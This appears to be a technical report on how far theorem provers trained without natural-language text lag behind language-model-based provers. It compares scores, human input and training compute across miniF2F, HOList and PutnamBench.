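# How far provers trained from scratch lag behind provers built on language models, and whether the gap can close

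## What counts as a prover trained from scratch, and how provers are tested

A formal prover is a program that searches for mathematical proofs that a proof assistant, such as Lean, HOL Light, Isabelle or Metamath, can check. The proof assistant is a separate program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules. People had been writing formal proofs by hand for decades before researchers began training neural networks to find them, around 2016. Some of these networks learn only from the formal system's axioms, the theorems in its library and sometimes the proofs in that library. Others start as general language models, trained on a large amount of internet text, and learn formal proof afterwards. Provers built on language models now hold the top scores on the common tests.

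It is still unclear how much of that lead comes from the text and how much from the computing power that tends to come with it. The question has drawn interest since AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that mastered Go and chess by playing against itself, because the same approach might work for mathematics. Some AI safety researchers are also interested because they would like proofs from a system that knows nothing about people or the world. For either purpose, one first has to establish what a given prover has learned from, which is hard to tell from the usual label, "trained from scratch".

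### A small proof, and why nobody has to trust its author

Take the statement that x + 0 = x for every natural number x. Bansal, Szegedy and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Reason in Large Theories without Imitation*, use it to show how a proof runs in HOL Light. The statement is the goal. A user, human or machine, attacks a goal with a tactic, a command that either closes the goal or replaces it with simpler ones. The tactic here, MATCH_MP_TAC, takes an already proved theorem as its argument. Theorems and definitions that a proof step may use in this way are premises, and the premise for this step is the principle of induction: whatever holds of 0, and passes from each number to the next, holds of every natural number. Applying it leaves two subgoals:

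- 0 + 0 = 0
- if x + 0 = x, then (x + 1) + 0 = x + 1

A second tactic, ARITH_TAC, does simple arithmetic and needs no premise. It closes both subgoals, which proves the theorem. The proof is a tree, with goals at the nodes and tactics on the branches. Each goal needs only one successful tactic, but every subgoal that tactic leaves needs its own proof.

Proofs are checked the same way whether a person or a program chose the tactics. In HOL Light, only a core of about 400 lines of code can create theorems, and the underlying programming language enforces this restriction. A bug in a tactic or a bad guess by a neural network can therefore make a proof fail but can't create a false theorem. *HOList* (Bansal, Loos and colleagues, 2019) connected HOL Light to machine-learning software and added a checker that sends each finished proof back through the core, so nobody has to trust the search program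 or the interface.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous conjecture about prime numbers. It was 17 million lines of Lean, too long for anyone to read. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the code compiled, that it proved exactly the statement experts had already vetted in Mathlib, Lean's main library, and that several independent checkers accepted the result.

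Readers must still trust the formal statement and the checker. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls a short spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel (its trusted core) and in other checkers during 2026, after AI models had become very good at finding them. The response was to run many independent checkers and to write some that are themselves proved correct. A weak check can also accept a wrong proof when nobody is trying to cheat. Kripner and Straka (2026), in *NanoProof*, ran their prover through an interface that skipped the kernel during the search, and the interface accepted 12 incorrect proofs. They now verify every final proof in Lean directly.

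### How a network guides the search

Finding a proof takes much more computation than checking one. Paliwal, Loos and colleagues (2019), in *Graph Representations for Higher-Order Logic and Theorem Proving*, gave their prover 41 tactics and a library of 19,262 theorems and definitions, of which around 10,000 are eligible as premises at an average step. Even if every tactic took exactly one premise, there would be about 400,000 possible moves at each goal and about 170 billion sequences of two moves.

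Their network narrows the choices by scoring tactics and premises. It converts the goal into a list of numbers, then scores each tactic and estimates how useful each premise would be for that goal. The search program tries the five highest-scoring tactics with the 20 highest-scoring premises as arguments, then repeats the process on each resulting subgoal. It stops when one complete branch closes or the budget runs out.

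Every successful proof is also training data, because each step pairs a goal with a tactic and premises that worked. The proofs may come from people, in which case the network learns by imitation, or from the prover's own earlier searches. Repeatedly searching for proofs and retraining on the ones found is called expert iteration. It is most likely to stall at the start, because a prover that finds no new proofs gets no new data to learn from.

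Newer systems vary this design. Kripner and Straka's NanoProof uses a network that writes the tactic as text and estimates how deep the remaining proof below a goal will be, so that the search can favour promising branches. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses a model that reasons at length and then writes a complete proof at once, without a search tree. If Lean rejects the proof, the model revises it using the error messages.

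### Five levels of human input

In *TacticZero*, Wu, Walder and colleagues (2021) use "from scratch" for a prover trained on no English prose. Kripner and Straka use it for one whose training began with ten billion tokens (word fragments) of mathematical text from the web. Both networks started from random weights, which is all the phrase strictly means. Provers can be sorted into five levels by the data they were then trained on, from least human input to most.

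1. Axioms only. Minimo, by Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, receives the axioms of propositional logic, arithmetic or group theory, makes up its own statements and tries to prove them.
2. Human theorem statements without proofs. DeepHOL Zero, the system in Bansal and Szegedy's paper, gets 10,214 theorems from the HOL Light library as exercises and has to find every proof itself. TacticZero does the same on a smaller scale in HOL4, a related proof assistant.
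3. Human formal proofs but no prose. The early DeepHOL, which came with the HOList software, first imitates proofs that people wrote in HOL Light and then improves on its own finds. Its input is pure formula, with a vocabulary of 1,254 distinct tokens.
4. Random weights, then web mathematics. NanoProof goes from its ten billion tokens of web text to 258,000 proof steps from Mathlib, and from there to practice on problems that software translated into Lean.
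5. A general language model fine-tuned for proving. Goedel-Prover-V2 starts from Qwen3, a family of general models from Alibaba, and takes its first training proofs from another language-model-based prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2.

The last two levels differ greatly in the amount of training text. Kripner and Straka say Qwen2.5, the predecessor of Qwen3, was trained on 18 trillion tokens, 1,800 times as many as NanoProof.

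In this report, a knowledge-isolated prover is one trained without natural-language text and without data made by a model that was trained on such text. Minimo, DeepHOL Zero and TacticZero clearly qualify. Early DeepHOL also meets the definition, but its inclusion is debatable. Formal proofs contain no sentences about the world, but they do record what a person chose to do at each step, so someone who wants to exclude all human influence from training might reasonably leave it out. NanoProof does not qualify, even though its training started from random weights, and Goedel-Prover-V2 is much further from qualifying.

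### Where human knowledge gets in anyway

Even without the web text, NanoProof would not have been isolated from language models, because its practice problems are 96,967 autoformalized statements, meaning that a machine, usually a language model, translated them from ordinary mathematics into Lean. The translator's knowledge of mathematics affects which problems the prover receives and whether they make sense. Lin and colleagues had people inspect a sample from an existing collection and found that more than 80% of the unsolved problems were wrongly formalized. They then trained a better translator, starting from 50,000 examples by Claude Sonnet 4, a general model from Anthropic. The new translator produced acceptable translations for 228 of 300 competition problems, compared with 161 for an earlier tool. A prover that has never processed English can therefore still depend on a language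 model for a good part of its training.

Theorem statements also carry human knowledge, even without their proofs. The HOL Light library is an ordered list of theorems, each of which a mathematician thought worth recording as a step toward later ones. DeepHOL Zero can use any earlier theorem in the list as a premise. Minimo has no such list and starts every proof from the axioms, and Poesia and colleagues point out that proofs without intermediate lemmas can be exponentially longer. So although neither system has seen a human proof, DeepHOL Zero benefits from decades of human judgement about which facts are useful, which Minimo lacks.

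Provers may also use tactics, which people program by hand. A tactic may do a single logical step or contain a whole decision procedure. In *MiniF2F*, Zheng, Han and Polu (2021) measured how much tactics contribute by writing a program that does no learning and tries a fixed list of Lean tactics in order. It proved 18.0% of their test problems, compared with 24.6% for GPT-f, an early language-model prover from OpenAI, with one attempt at each problem. In Metamath, which has no high-level tactics, GPT-f with a comparable amount of training proved 1.3%.

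In one of their examples, the network supplied the idea of the proof and a human-built tool did the algebra. The task is to prove that ab ≤ 1 whenever a² + b² = 2. Lean's tactic nlinarith can do the algebra but fails without hints. GPT-f called it with three, including that (a − b)² is never negative, which gives 2ab ≤ a² + b² = 2.

TacticZero also depends on such tools for its choice of theorems. Wu and colleagues trained and tested it on a total of 1,342 theorems, all of which they already knew to be provable with the tactics they had allowed.

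Whether any of this counts as contamination depends on the purpose. Tactics contain mathematical technique and nothing about people, so they hardly matter to someone who wants a prover ignorant of the world, but they matter a lot to someone asking how much mathematics a machine can find unaided. Autoformalized problems are a worry for both purposes.

### The two shared tests

miniF2F is the standard test for provers built on language models. Zheng and colleagues assembled 488 problems, half for testing and half for validation (tuning a system before the final test), and wrote them out in Lean and Metamath, with partial versions for Isabelle and HOL Light. The prover receives the formal statement and must return a formal proof. Although the paper's title calls the problems Olympiad-level, only 20 of the 244 test problems come from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Another 60 come from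 American school competitions, 130 from MATH, a collection of exercises in five grades of difficulty, and 34 are custom additions. Algebra and number theory dominate, because geometry and combinatorics were hard to express in most proof assistants. Some problems also became easier in translation. Where the original asks for all numbers with some property, the formal version usually states the answer and asks only for a proof that it is right.

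The test has two known defects that affect any comparison. First, it circulates in several versions, each with its own corrections. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) found that the formal and informal statements disagree for more than half of the problems, and published a repaired version. Many of these disagreements will not affect a prover that sees only the formal statements, but some made a problem easier than the original, so a difference of a point or two between scores on different versions means little. Second, the large base models may have seen the problems in training. The problems are published, many with solutions online, and Kripner and Straka note that nobody can check the models' undisclosed training text for them. Any such leak would inflate the scores of provers built on language models.

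HOList tests provers on something closer to everyday library work. Its main corpus, "complex", contains 16,623 theorems from HOL Light's library, on topology, multivariate calculus, complex analysis, measure theory and more. Of these, 10,214 are for training, 3,225 for validation and 3,184 for testing, and most published scores are for the validation set. When proving a theorem, a prover may use only what comes earlier in the library. The benchmark has two other corpora, one of 2,320 basic theorems that serve only as premises and one of 10,519 theorems from the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing.

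HOList works well for comparing training methods, because everything except the training data can stay fixed, but poorly for comparing provers across systems. Zheng and colleagues argue that library theorems are often artefacts of one implementation, and that scores on one library do not transfer to another.

This division is the main practical difficulty in measuring the gap. The papers that introduced Minimo, DeepHOL Zero, TacticZero and early DeepHOL report no miniF2F scores. Poesia and colleagues tested Minimo on 35 textbook theorems of logic and ten levels of a teaching game about natural numbers, and Wu and colleagues tested TacticZero on 268 theorems from HOL4. NanoProof and Goedel-Prover-V2 have no HOList scores. No direct comparison exists between the two ends of the scale, so much of the evidence has to come from systems in between.

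### Attempts, and three ways to state a gap

Scores on miniF2F are usually reported as pass@k, the share of problems the prover solves at least once in k attempts. The proof assistant rejects every failed proof, so wrong attempts only use up computing time. If a prover has probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, and attempts are independent, its chance of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If p is 2%, that chance is 48% after 32 attempts and nearly 100% after 1,000. Even thousands of attempts barely help when p is close to zero, so scores climb quickly at first and then flatten. The larger Goedel-Prover-V2 scores 88.1% with 32 attempts, 91.8% with 1,024 and only 92.2% with 8,192.

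Comparing provers at different values of k, the number of attempts allowed, can reverse their ranking. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2 beats the preview version of Kimina-Prover, a model ten times its size, by 75.6% to 68.9% at 32 attempts and by 82.0% to 80.7% at 8,192. Comparing Kimina's score at 8,192 attempts with DeepSeek's at 32 would make Kimina appear to be ahead by five points.

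Provers tested with the same k can still use different amounts of computation. One attempt by Goedel-Prover-V2 is a text of up to 30,000 tokens, while one attempt by NanoProof in its final test is a tree search of 512 rounds with tactics of at most 24 tokens each. HOList scores do not use k and normally come from one search per theorem within a time or size limit.

With that in mind, there are three useful ways to express how far knowledge-isolated provers are behind.

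- Percentage points at equal effort: the language-model-based prover's score minus the isolated prover's, on the same version of the same test, with the same budget per problem and ideally the same training compute. This is the easiest figure to read. It stops being informative near the ceiling, and the best reported miniF2F score is already 99.6%.
- Compute ratio at equal score: the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) the isolated prover needs to reach some score, divided by the number the language-model-based prover needs. Much depends on whether the base model's original training counts. A common estimate for that training is 6 × N × D, for N parameters and D tokens, so a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 18 trillion tokens costs about 7.6 × 10²³ FLOP before it has learned to prove anything.
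- Years of lag: the date an isolated prover first reached a score minus the date a language-model-based prover did. If no isolated prover has reached it yet, the time elapsed so far is a lower bound.

The time lag and the compute ratio can favour different provers. Suppose an isolated prover reaches 40% in 2026 using 10²¹ FLOP, and a prover based on a language model had reached 40% in 2022 using 10²² FLOP, including pretraining. The isolated prover is four years behind but used a tenth of the compute. The delay might then reflect only that few people had tried to build isolated provers.

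No published knowledge-isolated prover for general mathematics appears to have had anything near the compute behind the leading systems. TacticZero trained for two weeks on a single GPU. A full DeepHOL Zero run took 40 GPU-days, plus 25 years of CPU time spread over 2,000 machines. A raw difference in score or in years therefore combines the effect of missing text with the effect of much less compute. Of the three measures, only the compute ratio is meant to separate these effects, and it requires two provers that have reached the same score on the same test.

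## Scores and computing cost on miniF2F

Comparing provers that had similar data but used very different amounts of computing power helps separate the effect of human text on miniF2F scores from the effect of compute. Kripner and Straka compiled total compute figures for NanoProof and several other systems, partly from reported hardware and partly by estimate.

*HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux and colleagues, 2022) adapted AlphaZero's style of search to proofs. *ABEL* (Gloeckle, Limperg and colleagues, 2024) developed the approach further while training on only a few hundred examples. *BFS-Prover* (Xin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a general language model and used a much simpler search. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's attempt to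 do for proofs what AlphaZero did for board games.

The table is ordered from least compute to most. A prover at level 4 of human input starts with random weights and is trained on mathematical text, while one at level 5 is a general language model fine-tuned for proving.

| Prover | Score on the 244 test problems | Human input | Total compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoProof | 50.8%, 16 searches per problem | Level 4 | 3.8 × 10²⁰ |
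| ABEL | below 50.8% | Extends HyperTree Proof Search | 2.6 × 10²¹ |
| HyperTree Proof Search | 41.0%, 64 searches per problem | Level 4 | 3.4 × 10²² |
| BFS-Prover | 72.95%, accumulated over many searches | Level 5 | at least 7.6 × 10²³ |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 88.9%, largest reported budget | Level 5 | about 10²⁵, a rough estimate |
| AlphaProof, short search | 96.3%, 2 chip-minutes per problem | Level 4, plus problems translated by a level 5 model | 1.4 × 10²⁵ |
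| AlphaProof, retrained for each problem | 99.6%, 500 chip-days per problem | As above, plus problem variants from a level 5 model | 2.4 × 10²⁵ |

### What a prover can score without learning

No prover in the table is known to be knowledge-isolated, and the papers on the isolated provers report no miniF2F scores. The closest reference point is Zheng and colleagues' fixed list of tactics, which solved 44 of the 244 problems (18.0%), compared with 124 for NanoProof. An isolated prover with the same tactics could solve at least those 44 by trying the list first.

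As in GPT-f's proof that ab ≤ 1, tactics carry out much of the reasoning even on Olympiad problems. One problem from the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is to prove that (a + 2b + 3c + 4d) · aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ < 1, where a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 and the four numbers add up to 1. AlphaProof's solution, printed by Hubert and colleagues, has two main steps. The first uses a library theorem, the weighted inequality between geometric and arithmetic means, to show that aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ ≤ a² + b² + c² + d². The second uses the tactic nlinarith for the remaining algebra, with hints that include the cubes of a − b, b − c and c − d.

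The network picked the theorem and the hints. People had written the theorem's proof and the tactic, and an isolated prover could use both too. But it would have to learn from experience, without reading, which theorem suits which problem.

### NanoProof step by step

NanoProof uses the least compute of any prover in the table and is the easiest to inspect, because Kripner and Straka released its data, code and weights. It is a single network with about a billion parameters, trained first on web text, then on Mathlib proofs, and finally by trying to prove autoformalized statements.

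Each example from Mathlib includes the remaining depth of the proof, which the network learns to estimate. In the practice stage, a scheduler gives priority to problems that the prover solves sometimes but not always. Each attempt is a tree search of 64 rounds, with six tactics suggested at each new goal, and Lean rejects those that fail. The network keeps training on examples from finished proofs, while a tenth of its examples still come from Mathlib.

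The search takes many needless steps, so the system tries to remove them before it stores a proof. Otherwise, the network would learn to repeat them. In one run, this pruning shortened 59% of the proofs that had more than one step. A proof that x² + 49 = (x + 7i)(x − 7i) went from about thirty steps to three.

Three separate runs of the practice stage ended between 51.2% and 51.6% on the validation problems, so chance had little effect on the score. Kripner and Straka then ran the best of the three on the test problems with 16 searches of 512 rounds each, which produced the 50.8%. Provers built on language models scored about the same in 2024, when *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* reported an average of 51.6%.

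NanoProof is not knowledge-isolated, although it starts from random weights. It trains on web text, and even its vocabulary of word fragments comes from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Isolating it would require dropping the web text and finding another supply of practice problems. Nobody has measured how either change would affect its score. Kripner and Straka tested the removal of only one component, a technique for making the suggested tactics more varied, which added two points in very short searches.

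### HyperTree Proof Search and ABEL

HyperTree Proof Search used about ninety times as much compute as NanoProof and scored ten points lower, although both were trained on mathematical text and human proofs. Lample and colleagues trained HyperTree's 600-million-parameter network on six billion tokens of mathematics papers, then on 144,000 proof steps from Mathlib, and then on the results of its own searches.

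In each round, their search selects a whole partial proof. It picks a tactic for the main goal, then one for each resulting subgoal, and continues until it reaches goals it has not yet explored. The network estimates the chance of proving each open goal, and the search multiplies these chances because the proof fails if any subgoal can't be proved. A tactic that leaves two goals with chances of 0.9 and 0.1 is therefore worth 0.09, less than a tactic that leaves one goal with a chance of 0.3.

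Extra training raised the score only a little relative to the compute it used. Imitating human proofs alone took 50 A100-days (an A100-day is one Nvidia A100 chip running for a day) and gave 35.3%. One day of practice on many chips raised the score to 38.9%, with 230 A100-days of compute. A full week raised it another 1.7 points, to 40.6%, with 1,620 A100-days, about seven times as much. The 41.0% in the table comes from a different run, which practised on the statements of the validation half of miniF2F, without their proofs.

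A shortage of suitable problems may explain these returns. In the one-week run, the prover practised on only 327 statements apart from Mathlib's own theorems. It tried each of them about 250 times on the first day and solved 110, and by the end of the week it had solved 139. NanoProof had almost 97,000 statements to practise on, thanks to autoformalization. If the shortage did limit the one-week run, then language models help formal proving partly by supplying practice problems, which a prover could in principle get elsewhere.

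ABEL does not fully fit this explanation. Gloeckle and colleagues report results comparable to the best of 2024 after training on a few hundred examples. Kripner and Straka put its training at 96 A100-days, about a thirteenth of the figure they use for HyperTree Proof Search. *Bourbaki* (Zimmer, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a paper on another Lean prover, attributes ABEL's result to careful design of the training and search. Methods had evidently improved a lot as well.

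The isolated provers DeepHOL Zero and TacticZero date from 2019 and 2021, before HyperTree Proof Search, and nobody has rebuilt them with the methods of 2026. If four years of progress could make a text-trained prover score ten points higher with a ninetieth of the compute, some of the isolated provers' weakness may be due to their age.

### AlphaProof's pipeline

NanoProof's search closely follows AlphaProof's, and both systems go through the same training stages, but AlphaProof does so on a much larger scale. Its network has three billion parameters. It was trained first on 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, repeated about fifty times, and then on about 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib.

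AlphaProof also needed problems to practice on. AlphaZero could generate all its chess practice by playing, because every game starts from the same position. Mathematics has no such position, and Hubert and colleagues concluded that a prover needs a huge and varied stock of statements to start from. They built this stock with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general language model from Google. Experts translated about 2,500 problems into Lean as examples. To get more examples, the researchers had Gemini retranslate problems that already had a trusted Lean version, and AlphaProof tried to prove the new version equivalent to the old one. Each success became another training example for the translator.

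The finished translator turned about a million problems into some 80 million Lean statements, often producing several versions of the same problem. It correctly translated 60% of 50 past IMO problems at the first attempt, with 81% in algebra but only 33% in combinatorics. Wrong translations did less damage than one might expect, because AlphaProof is randomly told to prove or disprove each statement and can practice disproof on the false ones.

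AlphaProof then trained on these problems. Each attempt starts with a limit of 250 rounds of search, which grows by 17% for each recent failure on the same problem, up to 16,000 rounds. The network trains on its successful proofs and disproofs, with human proof steps making up a tenth of the mix. AlphaProof estimates the number of steps in the longest remaining branch, whereas HyperTree Proof Search multiplies chances of success. AlphaProof's method rewards splitting a goal into parts of similar difficulty.

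AlphaProof has a further stage, test-time reinforcement learning, for problems that a long search fails to solve. Gemini writes variants of the problem, such as special cases, generalizations and possible lemmas, and further variants of the promising ones, producing hundreds of thousands of statements per problem. A copy of AlphaProof trains on these statements until it proves the original problem or uses up its compute budget.

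AlphaProof therefore searches and learns from its results much as AlphaZero does, but unlike AlphaZero it did not start from scratch. It learned to read mathematics by training on human text and to use tactics by training on human proofs, and a language model produced all but a few thousand of its practice problems.

### Where two of the totals come from

The table's total for BFS-Prover covers only its base model, Alibaba's language model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, because Xin and colleagues did not fully disclose how much compute their own training used. Kripner and Straka used the formula 6 × parameters × tokens to estimate that pretraining a 7-billion-parameter model on 18 trillion tokens takes 7.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

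This is about 2,000 times NanoProof's total. Xin and colleagues also ran ten rounds of expert iteration on about 900,000 statements, many of them autoformalized. In each round, they first removed the problems the current model could solve with its most confident tactics, so that training concentrated on harder ones. In the rounds they show as examples, the average proof length rose from 10.2 tactics to 16.7.

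AlphaProof's total comes from hours of hardware use. The unit is a TPU-day, a day's work by one of Google's chips for neural networks. Kripner and Straka multiplied the chip's top speed of 918 trillion operations per second by the 86,400 seconds in a day, which makes one TPU-day about 7.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The stages add up as follows:

- learning from Mathlib proofs: 10 TPU-days, or 7.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP
- autoformalization: 100,000 TPU-days, or 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP
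- the main reinforcement learning: 80,000 TPU-days, or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- test-time reinforcement learning: 500 TPU-days for each of 244 problems, which makes 122,000 TPU-days, or 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

AlphaProof's compute totals 302,010 TPU-days, or 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 63,000 times NanoProof's total. Test-time learning is the largest item and contributes the least to the score. Without it, and with two minutes on one chip per problem, AlphaProof solves 235 problems, or 96.3%. Test-time learning uses 122,000 TPU-days to solve eight more problems. For each test problem, it uses about a hundred times the compute of NanoProof's entire training and evaluation.

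AlphaProof's short search is the fairer comparison for NanoProof. It runs for two minutes on one TPU, which is about 1.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per problem. NanoProof's final test took 6.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ per problem. NanoProof used about twice as much compute per problem and solved about half as many, so AlphaProof's advantage comes from its training.

This pair is also the closest in the table to a controlled comparison, because both provers use the same kind of search, go through similar stages and were scored on the same corrected version of miniF2F. From NanoProof to AlphaProof with the short search, compute grows about 38,000-fold and the score rises by 45.5 points, or roughly ten points for every tenfold increase in compute. Compute alone doesn't explain this rise, since the amount of text and the number of problems grew too, and gains must shrink as scores approach 100%.

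BFS-Prover falls below that line. It used 2,000 times NanoProof's compute, which should give a score of about 84%, but it scores 73%. A line based on two points is crude, but this comparison gives no evidence that starting from a general language model is efficient once its pretraining is counted. Prover builders can usually ignore that pretraining cost because they can download the model for free. A team building an isolated prover must pay for all of its prover's training.

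### What the totals leave out

Including pretraining can reverse the ranking of two provers by compute. ReProver, a small prover that retrieves useful premises from Lean's library, took 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP to train and 1.7 × 10²⁰ to evaluate, slightly less in total than NanoProof. But it started from a small Google language model, whose pretraining Kripner and Straka estimate at 10²¹ FLOP. With that included, ReProver used more than three times as much compute as NanoProof.

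AlphaProof's total omits pretraining too. Kripner and Straka describe the 10 TPU-days as its base training, but according to Hubert and colleagues, they cover only the training on Mathlib, which followed a general pretraining. Hubert and colleagues report that the network processed about 15 trillion tokens in pretraining, counting repeats. Even if every token had used all three billion parameters, pretraining would have taken 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1% of the total. The total also omits the training of Gemini, which may have taken more compute. Without Gemini, there would have been no translated problems and few of the variants.

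NanoProof's compute total has a similar omission. Its practice problems came from a public collection, NuminaMath-LEAN, and nobody has disclosed how much compute went into producing it. AlphaProof used 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to produce 80 million statements, or roughly 10¹⁷ each. At that rate, NanoProof's 96,967 statements would have taken nearly 10²² FLOP, about 25 times the rest of its total. The true figure could well be much lower, since people translated a sizable part of the collection by hand and DeepMind's process involved many rounds of improvement. Still, NanoProof's total is very low partly because others had already done this work.

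The totals are also calculated in two different ways. Those for NanoProof, ABEL, HyperTree Proof Search and AlphaProof are calculated as if every chip ran at top speed the whole time. BFS-Prover's is only the number of operations that pretraining needs. Chips seldom run at top speed, so the first method gives higher figures. For example, if Qwen's training ran at 40% of top speed, the first method would put BFS-Prover's total at 1.9 × 10²⁴, about 5,000 times NanoProof's rather than 2,000.

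The two methods give similar results for NanoProof's reading stage. Six operations per parameter per token, with a billion parameters and ten billion tokens, come to 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The estimate from chip-hours is 7.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which also includes the Mathlib lessons. The practice stage accounts for two thirds of NanoProof's total and is harder to estimate, because the chips probably spend part of that stage waiting for Lean. Lean runs on ordinary processors, which none of these totals include. HyperTree Proof Search ran Lean on 9,600 processor cores.

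Smaller discrepancies hardly matter at this scale. Lample and colleagues list 1,360 A100-days for their best run, but Kripner and Straka used a figure of 1,260. The higher figure would raise the total from 3.4 to 3.7 × 10²² FLOP.

The compute figure for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 is the least well supported in the table, because its developers disclosed none and Kripner and Straka chose 10²⁵ by analogy with models of similar size. Its human input is better documented. Zimmer and colleagues report that the general model DeepSeek-V3 broke hard problems into subgoals, and that its informal reasoning became training data together with the formal proofs of those subgoals. The prover therefore started from a language model and also learned from a language model's explanations.

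### Different tests, faulty problems and solutions on the web

The scores come from different numbers of attempts. NanoProof had 16 searches per problem and HyperTree Proof Search had 64. BFS-Prover's 72.95% counts every problem solved by any of its many searches, so it doesn't correspond to a fixed number of attempts per problem, and a fixed budget would give a lower figure. For DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Hubert and colleagues used the strongest result its developers had reported. More attempts can only raise a score, so the difference in searches, if anything, understates NanoProof's ten-point lead over HyperTree Proof Search.

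The versions of the test differ too. HyperTree Proof Search attempted the original problems in Lean 3, the predecessor of Lean 4, while NanoProof and AlphaProof attempted DeepMind's corrected set. The corrections removed two kinds of fault. Some statements were false, which lowered scores because no prover could prove them. Others had contradictory assumptions, which could raise scores because anything follows from a contradiction, so a prover could succeed without doing the intended mathematics.

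The false statements can't have distorted the recent scores much. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved 88.9% of the version it used, so at most 11.1% of those statements can have been false. An effect of that size could make two strong provers hard to compare. It could also explain the ten-point gap between HyperTree Proof Search and NanoProof, if the Lean 3 version had as large a share of false statements, but it could not explain the gap between 41% and 96%.

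The effect of leaked solutions is harder to bound. Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaProof's pretraining text might have included solutions in English. They removed all Lean code from that text to keep out formal proofs of test problems, and they dropped documents that resembled test problems before translating the rest. NanoProof's web text could also contain solutions, but anyone can search it, unlike the text used to train the base models of BFS-Prover and DeepSeek-Prover-V2.

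The best evidence that AlphaProof does more than reproduce its training data comes from the 2024 IMO. DeepMind froze the system before the organizers released the problems, and experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof proved three of them, including that year's hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. Each proof took two to three days of test-time learning. When a problem asked for an unknown answer, Gemini proposed 500 candidates, and AlphaProof disproved many of the wrong ones before attempting a full proof.

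Memorization therefore can't explain AlphaProof's ability as a whole, though it may have added some points on miniF2F that an isolated prover of equal skill would not get.

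## How the gap has moved since 2019, and what harder tests show

The record on miniF2F rose from about a quarter of the problems in 2021 to all but one in 2025. Isolated provers have no published scores on miniF2F, but one with the same tactics could always use Zheng and colleagues' fixed list of tactics, which solves 18.0% of the problems. It would therefore trail any other prover by at most that prover's score minus 18.0 percentage points.

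| Date | Prover | Score on miniF2F | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | GPT-f | 24.6%, one attempt | 6.6 points |
| 2022 | HyperTree Proof Search | 41.0%, 64 searches | 23.0 points |
| August 2024 | DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | 51.6%, average | 33.6 points |
| February 2025 | BFS-Prover | 72.95%, many searches | 55.0 points |
| April 2025 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 88.9%, largest budget | 70.9 points |
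| July 2025 | Seed-Prover | 99.6% | 81.6 points |

These are milestones, and some provers scored higher in between with larger budgets. The early gains were slow. *LeanDojo* (2023) reports that a second early prover scored 25.9% with one attempt, and 29.6% once it also learned by reinforcement from its own proofs. Scores jumped in 2025, when developers began training large language models to reason at length before writing Lean. Seed-Prover, from the Chinese company ByteDance, works this way and relies heavily on Lean's feedback. Goedel-Prover-V2, whose weights anyone can download, followed within days and scored 88.1% with 32 attempts.

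In 2021 the gap on miniF2F was small, whatever isolated provers would have scored. It may have reached 80 points four years later, but the test can't show how the gap has changed since. Only one of its 244 problems remains unsolved, so the score in the last column can rise by only 0.4 points, however much the leading provers improve. Any gain by an isolated prover would still count in full, so the measured gap could shrink while the real one widened. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) left miniF2F out of its tests because current models have essentially saturated it.

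### What isolated provers could prove, and when

The isolated provers share no test, so their record is a list of separate achievements.

- In 2019, DeepHOL Zero proved theorems from HOL Light's library of undergraduate and graduate mathematics without seeing a human proof. It did better than provers trained only on human proofs.
- In 2021, TacticZero proved more of its unseen HOL4 theorems than the automatic tools that came with HOL4.
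- In 2024, Minimo started from axioms alone and proved some textbook theorems of propositional logic and some levels of a teaching game about natural numbers.

This list doesn't show a trend. Minimo's theorems are much easier than DeepHOL Zero's, but Minimo also had no library to draw on, so the easier theorems don't show that isolated provers got worse.

In a related experiment, *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Levine, autumn 2026), two networks started from random weights and received no natural data. One network writes small programs, and the other tries to predict their output byte by byte. The first earns a reward for output at the edge of what the second can predict. With more computing power, the second network's predictions on real data improved at a steady rate, although it had never trained on any. Levine calls the work a proof of concept, and it doesn't test whether such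 a network could learn to prove theorems.

### PutnamBench

The Putnam is a competition for undergraduates in the United States and Canada, and its median score is typically zero out of 120. Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *PutnamBench*, translated its past problems into formal statements by hand, and the Lean version now has 672. One of the easiest is to prove that every composite number can be written as xy + xz + yz + 1 with x, y and z positive. If the number is ab, then x = a − 1, y = b − 1, z = 1 works, because the sum becomes (x + 1)(y + 1). GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, found these values, and Lean's algebra tactics completed the proof.

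Tsoukalas (2024) announced in July of that year that only one of the 640 Lean problems then available had been solved by any method, including neural and symbolic provers. Tactics alone therefore solve almost none of these problems, so the gap between provers trained from scratch and those built on language models could be as large as nearly 100 percentage points.

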